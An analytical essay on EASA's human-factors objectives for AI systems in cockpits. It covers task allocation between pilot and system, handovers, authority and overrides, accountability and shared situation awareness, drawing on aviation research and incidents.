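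The number of patterns matters because, under Objective HF-01, the system should be able to build its own situation representation. Under EASA's anticipated means of compliance, the applicant should ensure that the system has the relevant data "for each potential allocation pattern" for long enough to form an accurate picture. EASA presents this group of objectives as applying to Level 2B, so the 2A figures are only a comparison. EASA does not ask for a separate test of each of the 4,032 switches.

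The applicant can meet the data requirement for all 64 patterns with one arrangement, by supplying the system with the data for all six tasks throughout the flight, whoever is performing them. The system then already has the data it needs when it is given a task halfway through a descent.

The system's behaviour is harder to cover because the tasks affect one another. A system that controls only speed has to cope with the pilot's pitch inputs, which may be abrupt or late, while one that controls both speed and pitch has to cope only with its own. Good results when the system controls both are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform when it controls only speed, and a machine-learning model trained mostly on one allocation pattern may perform badly in the other. EASA also wants the system to diagnose problems and propose remedies in any allocation pattern (HF-06).

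The applicant can reduce the work by giving up some flexibility. If the six tasks move only in three fixed pairs, the number of patterns falls from 64 to 2^3 = 8, and the number of switches from 4,032 to 56. Putting speed and pitch in the same pair would also prevent these coupled tasks from being split between the two members. The applicant can also keep the important tasks out of the scheme. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) confines its strategy for adaptive delegation to non-critical support tasks.

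### Whether the system or the person should start a change

Researchers call automation adaptive if the system reallocates tasks and adaptable if the person does. Adaptive automation corresponds roughly to "modify" in HF-09, and adaptable automation to "accept the modification", so experiments comparing the two are directly relevant to an applicant's choice.

Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) made an early argument for adaptive automation in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions of a simulated flight task. They did the tracking and fuel management manually while automation handled the engine instruments, and they had to notice when the automation failed. In the middle of the second session, some of them were given the engine task for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they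 detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had never been given the task. Few people would ask to take back a dull monitoring job, so a purely adaptable system might never produce this benefit.

Another early pair of experiments compared the approaches more directly. In the first, the system used participants' brain activity to switch a tracking task between automatic and manual control. In the second, participants controlled the allocation themselves. They reported a higher workload than people using the brain-based system, and controlling the automation was associated with poorer performance on a resource-management task. These results are consistent with the idea that deciding how to divide tasks adds to a person's work.

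Later comparisons favour adaptable automation over adaptive automation. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), a review, notes that adaptable systems give people extra decisions to make. But it reports that Calhoun's 2022 summary of experiments comparing the two approaches found that people tend to prefer adaptable automation, perform better with it and feel less workload. This is possibly because unexpected changes also take effort. A pilot who finds that the system has just taken the throttles has to work out what happened and why, which may be more tiring than making the decision.

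In the newest direct comparison of adaptive and adaptable control, Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski (2025) had people assemble gearboxes with a robot in a laboratory. The results did not consistently favour either kind of control, and the researchers concluded that the better choice may depend on the task.

*Teaming with Technology*, a meta-analysis of experiments from 2000 to 2025 in industrially relevant settings, found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust developed better when an event or the person's own state triggered a change in automation, and when the person could see the change and override it quickly. When the system switched in response to measured performance, and did so opaquely or at a bad moment, it could erode trust, narrow people's attention or make it harder for them to retain skills. Cockpits differ from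 factories, but a sudden, unexplained change of duties is unlikely to be easier to handle during an approach.

Using a person's state to trigger a change in task allocation is also difficult. EASA suggests elsewhere in its guidance that a system could detect time-critical situations partly from stress in the end user's voice. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* warns against moving too quickly from measurement to intervention, because a credible measurement may not identify a mental state, a mental state may not predict harm, and a prediction does not by itself justify intervening. For example, a pilot may sound stressed because the cockpit is noisy. An applicant that wanted to reallocate tasks based on voice stress would need evidence for each step.

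In *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), novice and expert pilots carried out preflight tasks with guidance from a language model that adapted to their cognitive state. The researchers expected the guidance to make pilots faster and reduce errors. Pilots were not appreciably faster with it and made more errors, although they generally liked the system and its rules for managing memory load seemed to work. The researchers suspected complacency. The system adapted its advice but did not take over any of the pilots' work, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how to divide tasks. It is still a reason not to put much weight on what pilots say they prefer, including the preference for adaptable automation.

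Much less evidence comes from flight itself. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* presents STAR-SKY, a simulation testbed for studying how to shift tasks between people and machines, and reports first data from a pilot study. On the present evidence, an applicant has to show that the particular changes a design allows come at times when the crew can handle them, because calling the design adaptive or adaptable is not enough to justify it.

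### Handing over a task

People can still be slow to take a task back from automation even when they are willing and trained. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* tested people who had to find conflicts between aircraft with the help of automation that sometimes missed one. Those with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts than those with the lower degree. In that time, two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each get about three nautical miles closer, and the usual minimum separation en route is five. The group with more automation also showed a trend towards lower workload, but it was not statistically significant.

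The people in this experiment had to discover for themselves that they were needed. A planned handover can be safer because the system can announce it. When one pilot hands the controls to another, the first says "you have control" and the second answers "I have control", so both know when the responsibility moves. A handover between a pilot and a system needs an equivalent procedure, and it should cover the state of the task as well as who is responsible for it. For example, if the airbrakes are extended when a pilot takes back control of the speed, the pilot needs to know.

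Under EASA's rule, a task cannot belong to both the person and the system at once, but the rule does not explicitly forbid a task from belonging to neither. This matters most in a handover. For example, the system might offer the radio back to a pilot who is dealing with a warning light and does not hear the offer. If the system then stops answering, nobody will answer the controller's next call. A simple safeguard is for the one handing over the task to keep it until the other confirms.

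Long-lasting changes can also cause confusion. A pilot who gives the system the radio "for the rest of the flight" may have forgotten this three hours later, especially after a rest break or several smaller changes. The system should therefore display the current pattern at all times, so that the crew does not have to rely on memory. Remembering the pattern gets harder as the number of possible patterns grows. A crew can learn four patterns by heart, but it would have to read the display to know which of 64 it is in.

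The direction of the handover also affects workload. When the system takes a routine task from a busy pilot, it removes work, though the pilot still has to supervise the result. When it hands a task back, often because the situation has become difficult, it adds work. The FAA similarly says that automation in general may reduce workload in normal operations and increase it in demanding situations such as failures. A designer could therefore let the system take on minor tasks with little formality but require it to warn the pilot before returning one. The warning has to come early enough for the pilot to finish what they are doing, so the system must detect that it is approaching its limits while it can still do the task.

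## Who decides and who can overrule

A pilot can give away a task and still keep the last word on it. A captain who lets the first officer fly the approach, for example, can still order a go-around. EASA deals with this through authority, the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval. It describes the end user's authority as full at Level 2A and partial at Level 2B, based on four degrees of human control:

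| Degree | Level | What the end user can do | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | 2A | Actively monitor, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| Supervised | 2B | Actively monitor and intervene in every action | Partial |
| Safeguarded | 3A | Oversee, and override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it | Limited, upon alerting |
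| Non-supervised | 3B | Nothing, because there is no end user | Not applicable |

Under both directed and supervised control, the end user watches the system and can stop any action. But the end user can cross-check every decision only under directed control. Under supervised control, the system takes some decisions in "relative independence", while the end user and the system maintain shared situation awareness.

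### A landing that continues unless the pilot objects

One of EASA's examples of Level 2A is an automatic landing. At decision height, where the crew must go around unless they have the required view of the runway, the system decides to continue. The pilot can overrule it and go around, but if the pilot does nothing, the aircraft lands.

The system has then made a decision without the pilot's approval, which is what EASA means by authority. Yet the pilot is supposed to have full authority at Level 2A. EASA's overview of the levels makes this harder to understand by describing all of Level 2 as "a partial release of authority to the system". Proposed Issue 03 may keep similar wording, since mefby reports that it has a "progressive release of partial authority" at Level 2.

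One solution is to say that the pilot and the system can both have authority. At Level 2A the pilot never needs the system's approval, so the pilot's authority is full even if the system decides some things alone. This fits the EU's rules of the air, which give the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft". A captain has this authority even though the first officer makes decisions too. But at Level 2B the pilot doesn't need the system's approval either, so the pilot's authority would be full at both levels.

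Another solution is to treat the pilot's silence as approval. Whether this works depends on how much time the pilot has. At 140 knots on a normal three-degree approach, an aircraft descends about 12 feet per second, so it takes about 16 seconds to reach the ground from 200 feet but only four from 50 feet. A pilot who says nothing for four seconds may agree with the system or may still be working out what it is doing. Silence would also count as approval at Level 2B, so this solution doesn't distinguish the two levels either.

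The pilot could instead be treated as having approved the landing in advance by switching on the automatic landing function. This interpretation fits the word "directed" and is convincing for a system that checks a few known conditions. It is less convincing if a machine-learning model uses camera images to determine whether the runway is clear, because the pilot approved the procedure without knowing what the model's output would be. A pilot who tells a Level 2B system to handle the radio for the rest of the flight also approves its actions in advance.

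The best solution is probably to require a cross-check at Level 2A, so that the pilot can check each decision before it takes effect. At Level 2B, the system could take some decisions before the pilot knew about them, and the pilot could then only stop the resulting actions. This keeps the levels distinct, but EASA would have to redefine authority as something like the ability to decide without giving the other member a chance to check. A simple system that decides faster than a pilot can follow would also no longer qualify for Level 2A. The landing decision at 50 feet would be a borderline case.

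EASA's classification notes weaken even this solution, because they require that the end user be able to intervene in "every decision-making and/or action implementation" at both 2A and 2B. An applicant would be wise not to rely on the words "full" and "partial". It could instead record, for each decision, who makes it, when the other member finds out, how long that member has to object and what happens if nobody responds.

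### Overruling at Levels 2B and 3A

The difference between Levels 2B and 3A is clearer. At Level 2B, the pilot can overrule the system for any reason. If a virtual co-pilot chooses the most economical altitude and the pilot wants a smoother ride, the pilot can change the altitude. At Level 3A, EASA allows an override only when safety or security requires it. The operator of a drone fleet could end a flight after an alert, but could not change a drone's route just because another route looked better.

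This limit raises the question of who decides whether safety is at stake. If the operator decides, the override has to work at all times, and the limit is only an instruction about when to use it. If the system decides, it can lock the operator out if it wrongly concludes that everything is fine. Relying on alerts creates a similar problem, because an operator who isn't watching continuously may miss a failure that triggers no alert.

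According to mefby, EASA describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3 in Proposed Issue 03. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful human. This separate system could catch a failure the main system missed, but probably not if both relied on the same faulty sensor.

Some airliner equipment already overrules pilots. In normal operation, the flight controls of a modern Airbus stop the pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall the aircraft, however hard the pilot pulls. These protections contain no machine learning, so they have no AI level. A machine-learning version would fail EASA's condition for Level 2, because the pilot could not intervene in every action. It would not fit Level 3A well either, because the pilot could not override it even for safety. On EASA's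 scale, a person has less control only when the system has a larger role, but a system can have a very small role and absolute control within it.

### Asking first or waiting for a veto

A system can give a person a say in its decisions in two ways. Under management by consent, it proposes an action and waits for the person to approve it. Under management by exception, it acts unless the person objects. If a distracted person does not answer, the action goes ahead only under management by exception.

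EASA uses both consent and management by exception in Objective HF-04. If the system takes a decision that "requires validation based on procedures", it should be able to ask the end user for a cross-check. EASA compares this with the "two man rule" in current operations, which catches errors and keeps the second person aware of what the first is doing. The cross-check sounds like consent, but in the anticipated means of compliance, EASA describes a Level 2A system as giving feedback that allows the end user to "double check or veto" any decision or action, which could be management by exception. The mention of 2A is odd because EASA presents this group of objectives as applying to 2B.

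HF-04 requires the system to request validation only if a procedure calls for it. When it does, the applicant should leave the end user enough time to intervene, given how much information there is to absorb and how critical the action is. The system should also use a suitable channel, such as a visual message for a pilot who is listening to the radio. EASA does not specify what the system should do if it gets no response. Its guidance on explanations has a similar gap, since a system that can lower the undercarriage should inform the crew beforehand "for acknowledgement or not".

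Consent, which seems the safer choice, only helps if the person can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. The pilots flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control clearances, and each descent contained a different conflict. Either the clearance contained incompatible goals, or the aircraft's automation implemented it inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation. They did particularly badly when the automation had implemented the clearance inappropriately.

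A pilot can check a clearance by reading it, but checking how the automation will carry it out requires some understanding of how the automation works. This experiment used an older kind of automation, and the check is likely to be harder with a learned model. A request for approval should therefore show what the aircraft will do as well as the goal. For example, "Descend at idle with full airbrake, reaching 10,000 feet one mile before the restriction" gives the pilot more to check than "Descend to meet the height restriction?", which is easy to approve without knowing how the aircraft will descend.

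Management by exception has a different weakness, which is that it is hard to judge when to intervene. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied a proposed form of air traffic control in which aircraft would choose their own paths and controllers would step in only when necessary. They briefed controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the rules and presented them with situations that could arise. Controllers who stepped in early had little evidence to justify it and took on extra work, but if they waited for clear evidence, they had little time left to solve the problem. A pilot with a veto over a Level 2 system could face the same dilemma.

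Whether consent or a veto is better depends on what happens if the person stays silent. Continuing a landing by default is riskier than abandoning it, because a go-around usually gives everyone more time. A designer could require consent for actions that are hard to reverse, such as shutting down an engine, and allow a veto for those that are easy to undo.

Many people in aviation are reluctant to let a system act first, even with a fairly safe default. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, surveyed 231 aviation professionals for EASA about hypothetical systems. One was an assistant that sounds a warning and automatically starts a go-around, which the pilot can override. Of the 188 people who answered the acceptance question, 50% would accept it to some degree and 34% would not. A larger share, 59% of 200 respondents, at least somewhat trusted the system to be as safe as manual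 flying. Some respondents apparently trust the system's judgement but don't want it to act on that judgement. The survey asked about an imagined system, so it is weak evidence of what pilots would do with a real one.

### When the pilot's plan looks wrong

The system may also have reason to question the pilot's decisions. EASA covers this in three objectives, which differ mainly in how much time is available.

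Objective HF-05 applies to complex situations in normal operations, such as a continuous descent through busy airspace. A pilot under high workload can become fixed on one plan. The system should predict the outcome of the pilot's actions, compare it with its own solution and, if they differ, propose at least one alternative. It should describe each option by, for example, time, workload, route miles and time at the preferred altitude, and make its reasons available. The pilot can accept or reject the proposal. For example, the system might suggest a route that is 12 miles longer but avoids a steep descent, and the pilot might reject it because it passes too close to a storm.

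Under Objective HF-07, the system should detect poor decision-making when time is short, alert the end user and help. EASA suggests the system could recognise a time-critical situation from the phase of flight, the end user's rate of interaction with the system or stress in their voice. It should then identify a better option and communicate it early enough for the end user to act.

EASA judges a decision by the information available to the person who made it. This is a fair way to judge a pilot after an accident, but a poor basis for triggering a warning. A pilot who continues towards a runway without knowing that a vehicle is on it has not made a poor decision by this standard, yet a system that has detected the vehicle should still warn the pilot. An applicant should therefore base the warning on the likely outcome, whether or not the pilot's reasoning was sound.

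Under Objective HF-08, the system should be able to propose alternatives and support its positions, choosing what information to present and how. This conflicts slightly with EASA's guidance on explanations, under which the end user does not need a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation. A very short reason, such as "Go around, runway occupied", can satisfy both. It takes about two seconds to say, and the pilot can check it by looking outside. The system can explain more fully after the danger has passed.

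### After the pilot rejects a warning

Under a corollary to HF-05, the system should be able to "process and act upon" the rejection of a proposal. EASA doesn't explain what acting on a rejection involves. The system could drop the subject, offer a different solution or adjust its own tasks to the pilot's plan. HF-07 has no such corollary, although it covers the situations where a wrong rejection is most dangerous.

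Suppose the system advises a diversion because fuel is getting low, and the pilot refuses. The system is right. At Level 2 it cannot divert anyway, because the pilot has the final say. But several questions remain open:

- whether it may repeat the warning, and how often;
- whether it should keep helping with a plan that it predicts will fail;
- whether it may inform anyone else, such as the airline or the controller.

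Many airlines train the pilot monitoring to speak up again, more firmly, if the other pilot does not respond, and to take control as a last resort. A Level 2 system could follow the early steps, but taking control and keeping it against the pilot's will would violate EASA's condition that the end user can always intervene.

Letting the system automatically overrule the pilot would be a mistake, because many of its warnings may be wrong. If 10 of 1,000 time-critical decisions are poor, a system that flags nine of them but also flags 5% of the 990 good decisions would produce about 59 warnings, of which only nine (15%) would be correct. A pilot who rejected every warning would usually be right. If the system flagged only 0.5% of the good decisions, it would produce about 14 warnings, of which 64% would be correct. An applicant should report both the share of poor decisions the system detects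 and the share of its warnings that are correct, because they matter equally.

Pilots also sometimes have good reasons for decisions that look wrong. *Safeguarding Pilot Authority*, a European Cockpit Association paper on the legal basis of pilots' authority, cites a US rule that lets the pilot in command take actions necessary for safety even if those actions break operational rules. A pilot with a fire on board may deliberately exceed a speed limit to reach the runway sooner. A system trained on ordinary flights could easily classify this as a poor decision, so the pilot needs a quick way to silence it.

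For a few kinds of warning, aviation procedures specify in advance whose instruction takes priority. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The collision-avoidance equipment on one aircraft had issued an instruction to climb, while the controller told the crew to descend. They descended, and so did the crew of the other aircraft, following their own equipment. International procedures now direct pilots to follow the equipment even if the controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

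An applicant could propose a similar rule for a Level 2B system, with a short list of warnings that pilots must follow unless they see a specific danger in doing so. Pilots could freely reject all other advice, and the system would repeat it only if the facts had changed. In the fuel example, it might repeat its advice if the headwind became stronger. Requiring pilots to follow a warning is justified only if such warnings are almost always correct, which was the case for collision avoidance but still has to be shown for a new machine-learning system.

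### How people respond to advice

Controllers sometimes reject good advice because it is not how they would have solved the problem. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn (2016) showed this in an experiment with 16 controllers, reported in *Strategic Conformance*. The controllers received what they believed was automated advice on resolving conflicts between aircraft. Some of it was a replay of their own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different but workable one. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster.

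A developer could therefore raise acceptance by making the system imitate its user. But this would defeat much of the purpose of HF-05, since a system that has learned a pilot's habits is less likely to detect when one of those habits is a mistake. It might be better to match the pilot's style on minor matters, such as which way to turn around a storm, but keep the system's assessments independent where safety is at stake.

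Two recent cockpit studies are not a good basis for estimating how often a crew will reject a correct warning from a Level 2B system. *LeRAAT* (2025) connected a language model to the X-Plane flight simulator so that it could, for example, recommend an alternate airport after a system failure. Professional pilots took part in an initial evaluation of whether its recommendations were relevant. *AdaptiveCoPilot* compared adaptive guidance with random guidance and a plain checklist, but it involved only eight pilots and measured their task performance, not whether they accepted or rejected advice.

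*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a design that would suit this question better, although its participants were cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the general public. They classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After giving each initial answer, they saw a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The AI's recommendation could be accurate or inaccurate, and its confidence high or low.

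Recording a decision before and after the advice shows whether people kept a wrong answer despite good advice or abandoned a right one because of bad advice. An acceptance rate alone would not reveal these errors. An applicant could run the same test with pilots in a simulator, using diversion decisions instead of aircraft shapes. The test would have to include time pressure, given how much it hurt pilots' performance in Olson and Sarter's experiment.

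### Who is accountable

In Issue 02, EASA says the end user "consistently remains accountable for the operations" at Level 2. It considers accountability at Levels 1 and 2 unchanged from current practice and expects to need special arrangements only at Level 3. Proposed Issue 03 uses slightly weaker wording, describing the human at Level 2B as "still predominantly responsible". In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still listed who remains responsible under advanced automation as a question for authorities to ask.

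This position has the advantage of matching existing law. Under the EU's rules of the air, the pilot in command is responsible for operating the aircraft in accordance with those rules "whether manipulating the controls or not". Captains already answer for flights on which the first officer or the autopilot does most of the flying. Keeping the rule also means that somebody on board always has a duty to intervene and nobody can excuse a bad decision by blaming the software.

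Pilots' associations want people to keep authority as well as accountability. de Vos reports that the European and international associations jointly hold that command, accountability and final decisions must remain human. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association goes further: it wants humans to be the "sole decision-making authority" and warns against rules that could be read as granting operational authority to AI. By EASA's definition, Level 2B gives AI some operational authority, and the automatic landing suggests that Level 2A may too.

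The strongest objection is that accountability is only fair if the person could have done something. A pilot with four seconds to question a landing decision, or one who approves a plan without being able to see its flaw, has the right to overrule the system but little practical ability to do so. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the result to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame in the same way, protecting the technology and its makers. One respondent to Berlenga's survey made the same point: "I would fear that any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine".

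The survey also tested this directly. Berlenga asked respondents to imagine a control centre in which a digital executive controller detects and resolves conflicts automatically, while a human planning controller coordinates traffic into and out of the sector. The two collaborate towards a common goal. The digital controller fails and two aircraft come too close, without further consequences. Respondents could choose one party as responsible and one as accountable:

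| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Air navigation service provider | 34.2% | 39.0% |
| Designer of the digital controller | 22.9% | 13.0% |
| Approval or oversight authority | 15.6% | 27.3% |
| Manufacturer of the digital controller | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Human planning controller | 12.6% | 5.6% |

Only about one in 18 respondents would hold the human controller accountable, which seems hard to reconcile with EASA's position. However, the human controller in this scenario is a planner who coordinates traffic, and the description does not include supervising the digital controller. If it did, more respondents might have blamed the planner. The question also concerns a failure of the system, whereas EASA refers to accountability for the whole operation. Of the 231 respondents, 227 wanted accountability for highly automated and AI-based systems to be regulated.

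The pilot is accountable for the flight but not liable for every defect. EU occurrence-reporting law includes "just culture", under which front-line staff should not be punished for actions in line with their experience and training, but they can still be punished for gross negligence. Manufacturers can also be liable for defective products. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. These rules make EASA's position more reasonable, but they mostly help after something has gone wrong.

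A fairer arrangement would hold pilots accountable only for what they could realistically control. EASA comes close to this in the conference paper, where it accepts that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic. An applicant could answer with simulator results showing how often pilots notice a bad decision by the AI and overrule it in time. If they rarely do, the applicant should not be able to rely on the pilot's override as a safeguard, and blaming a pilot who failed to use it would be hard to justify.

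## Shared situation awareness

A pilot needs good situation awareness to overrule a bad decision in time. Researchers usually follow the engineer Mica Endsley in dividing situation awareness into three levels. The National Academies report lists these as perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status in the near future.

Suppose the left fuel tank holds 400 kilograms less than the right. A pilot reaches the first level of situation awareness by reading both gauges, the second by realising that the tank is leaking, and the third by working out that the aircraft can no longer reach its destination. Errors at each level need different remedies. A brighter gauge helps a pilot who has not noticed the imbalance, but not one who noticed it and thought the engines were burning fuel unevenly.

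EASA chose the term "situation representation" to avoid personifying the machine, but Issue 02 defines it in three steps similar to those of situation awareness. The system collects data on the environment, its own state and the end user, processes the data, and extrapolates to the near future. The clearest difference is that the second step is "processing" rather than comprehension. This is practical for a regulator because an applicant can show that a system calculated the remaining range correctly without having to prove that it understood the situation.

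### What the system collects and passes on

The system needs data over a period of time to build its representation under Objective HF-01. A single reading of the fuel tanks can show an imbalance but not whether it is growing. The system also has to process the data within a time "that the end user would deem acceptable". Pilots may not be good judges of this, since they may not notice that a displayed value is several seconds old. An applicant would do better to set a limit for each task, because a delay that is harmless in a fuel calculation could be dangerous in a collision warning.

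Under Objective HF-02, the system should reinforce the end user's awareness. EASA expects the system to monitor more parameters than a person can, and the end user to consult it. The system should pass on only information that is relevant to the phase of operation, that the end user has asked for, or that bears on the end user's tasks.

This selection could leave out the fuel leak, because in cruise the pilot may not have asked about fuel and the fuel task may belong to the system. A rule that the system always reports anything that changes the expected outcome of the flight, whoever has the task, would be safer than relying on the argument that a leak is relevant to every phase of flight.

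Making a system's reasoning visible improves collaboration but can add workload and slow decisions, according to the research survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025). The pilot also needs to know how reliable the system's output is likely to be. *Concept for a Future Digital Co-Pilot from a Teamwork Perspective* (Papenfuß, Bruder and Rankova) reports that people in aviation teams listen for signs that a partner is stressed or lacks confidence. A synthetic voice may sound equally calm whether the system's confidence is 99% or 60%, so the system has to communicate its confidence in some other way.

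Under Objective HF-03, a system should support shared situation awareness, which EASA describes as a "collective understanding and perception of a situation". The end user and the system both gather, exchange and interpret information until they reach a common understanding. The shared awareness should reflect that of the end user, and the system should be able to modify its own situation awareness at the end user's request. EASA does not specify how much the system's and the end user's situation awareness must overlap, or how an applicant should measure the overlap.

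### When the pilot's picture is wrong

The two conditions in HF-03 are hard to reconcile with Objective HF-07, under which the system should detect the end user's poor decisions. An incident in Paris in May 2022 illustrates the problem.

An altimeter derives altitude from air pressure, so the crew has to enter the local pressure. A controller gave the crew of an Airbus A320 a setting of 1011 hectopascals instead of 1001. Near sea level, each hectopascal corresponds to about 28 feet, so the aircraft was about 280 feet lower than its altimeters showed. The crew was flying an approach that relied on the altimeters for vertical guidance. On a normal three-degree path, this error brings an aircraft to the ground about 0.7 nautical miles before the runway. The crew could not see the runway and went around, but the aircraft came within about six feet of the ground.

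Suppose a Level 2B system had been on board and had received the correct pressure from the airport's digital weather broadcast. Its representation would have put the aircraft 280 feet lower than the pilots believed. If the pilots had then told it that the pressure was 1011 hPa, and it had replaced its own value as HF-03 seems to require, its altitude estimate would have matched theirs. The approach would have looked normal, and the system would have had no reason to warn anyone.

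The system can keep two records, one of its own estimate and one of what the pilot appears to believe, so that the shared picture includes the pilot's view without replacing everything else. EASA's definition of situation representation allows this, since it covers the state of the end user. When the records differ, the system can report the difference with a message such as "Altimeters set to 1011, airport broadcast gives 1001."

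The system still has to accept corrections, because the pilot is sometimes the better source. A pilot may see that a storm has moved since the last weather update, or may have heard a controller close a runway. An applicant could let the system accept such facts at once if the system cannot observe them itself. If it has an independent source, as with the air pressure, it should keep both values until someone resolves the conflict. The pilot would still decide what the aircraft does in the meantime.

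The system can easily record what the pilot believes the altimeter setting to be, because the pilot enters it. It has much less evidence of whether a pilot has misunderstood a fuel imbalance, unless the pilot says something or acts on the mistake. Asking the pilot "Do you want to treat this as a leak?" may be the only reliable way to find out.

### Why a Level 2A system needs a matching picture

EASA writes that cooperation "does not imply a shared vision" between the end user and the system. Yet in the anticipated means of compliance for Objective HF-27, which deals with errors in human-AI teamwork, EASA asks the applicant to show through user trials that the system's representation is "representative of the situation awareness of the end user". This applies to both Levels 2A and 2B.

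The two statements are compatible if matching and sharing are different. Two people who read the same departure board have matching information about a train even if they never speak. A Level 2A assistant that configures an aircraft for landing must have the same runway, landing weight and planned flap setting as the pilot, but it does not have to discuss them. The applicant could list the facts that the assistant's tasks depend on and show that they match in the trials. For a Level 2B system, the applicant would also have to show that the pilot and the system can find and resolve differences.

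EASA does not explain the requirement in this way. HF-01 applies only to Level 2B, so a Level 2A applicant has to compare the pilot's awareness with a representation that EASA does not require it to build. For a simple assistant, this representation may be only a few stored values.

A system that cannot discuss differences can most easily match the pilot's understanding of the situation by using the same sources. For example, the assistant might read the runway from the flight computer that the pilot programs. If the pilot enters the wrong runway, the assistant will have the wrong runway too, and the trial would record a perfect match.

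### Different accounts of a team's awareness

Researchers disagree about what it means for a team to be aware of a situation, and what an applicant would have to demonstrate depends on which account it chose. Suppose a hydraulic failure has increased the distance the aircraft needs to land.

| Account | What it means | What the applicant would demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared awareness | The members have the same awareness of the matters they have in common | Pilot and system both have the correct landing distance |
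| Team awareness | Each member has the awareness needed for their own responsibilities | Whoever chooses the runway has the landing distance |
| Interactive awareness | The right member passes on the right information in time | The system reports the new distance before the pilot commits to a runway that is too short |
| Distributed awareness | Awareness belongs to the people, equipment and procedures as a whole | The distance is available somewhere in the cockpit, and the procedures bring it into the decision |

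The definitions of shared and team awareness come from Endsley and her colleagues. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) uses the interactive definition, in which the information must help the team overcome an unexpected event. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* describes the view behind distributed awareness, which treats the person and the technology as one coupled system that keeps control.

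Most theory about shared situation awareness began with human teams. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* explains that researchers left machines out because ordinary machines had no awareness to contribute. It describes a 2023 model, Agent Teaming Situation Awareness, that treats both people and AI systems as agents. Each agent has its own understanding of the situation and its own actions, and another layer covers what the team understands and controls together.

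EASA's wording in HF-03 is closest to shared awareness, while the selection rules in HF-02 fit team awareness better. Taken literally, shared awareness is too strict a requirement, because a pilot does not need to know every engine temperature that the system monitors. Distributed awareness may be too lenient, since a landing distance counts as available even if it is on a page that nobody opens. The National Academies committee warned that it is not enough for some members to have information if the member who needs it lacks it.

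How much situation awareness the pilot and the system need to share also depends on how tasks can move between them. If the system always controls the speed, the pilot needs to know the target and whether the system is holding it. If the pilot may have to take over the speed at short notice, they also need to know about any approaching limit. The committee listed how much shared awareness a human-AI team needs as an open research question, including whether flexible task allocation requires more than rigid allocation.

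An applicant therefore cannot rely on the literature to determine how much situation awareness the pilot and the system should share. It could first list the information both must have in each allocation pattern, then use the interactive account to test whether they exchange new information in time. The test is more demanding than the list, because accurate information on both sides at the start of an approach is of little use if only the pilot or only the system learns that the wind has changed.

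### How to measure awareness

The best-known measure is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers stop a simulation at an unexpected moment and blank the displays. They then ask the pilot questions at each of the three levels, such as how much fuel is in the left tank, why it is lower than the right, and how much will remain on landing. The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's record.

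Freeze-and-question tests are better than asking pilots to rate their own awareness. A pilot with the wrong altimeter setting might give a high rating because nothing seems wrong. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* describes these tests as robust but warns that the interruption may disrupt the task. Pilots who expect more questions may also start memorising values they would normally look up.

Some researchers try to estimate awareness from eye movements, brain activity and heart rate, without stopping the task. The review *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* finds that combining physiological, behavioural and system data predicts awareness better than any single measure. Such data could help a system detect that a pilot has not looked at the fuel gauges for ten minutes. They are much less useful for finding out what the pilot believes. In the Paris incident, a pilot could have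 looked at the altimeter regularly and still been wrong about the altitude.

A freeze test can cover part of a machine's representation, and in some ways a machine is easier to test than a human. The applicant can record the system's values at the freeze and compare them with the simulator's. The applicant can also check any prediction the system explicitly produces, such as the fuel remaining on landing. Information that a neural network uses internally but never outputs is harder to check. The applicant could ask a language model the questions, but a correct answer would not prove that the system uses the same information when it controls the aircraft. The applicant would also have to change the facts in the simulator and check that the system's actions change accordingly.

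Even with good answers from both, measuring only how often the pilot and the system agree can be misleading. Suppose an applicant puts the same 100 questions to a pilot and a system, and tests two designs:

| Result | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 82 |
| Only the pilot right | 2 | 4 |
| Only the system right | 3 | 12 |
| Both wrong in the same way | 15 | 2 |
| Total agreement | 95 | 84 |

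The pilot and the system share 15 errors in Design A and two in Design B, and they cannot find shared errors by comparing their pictures. Design A still looks better on a test of whether the pictures match. It could result from a system that copies the pilot's entries, or from a pilot who relies on the system's display for almost everything. HF-02, under which pilots are expected to consult the system, encourages this reliance.

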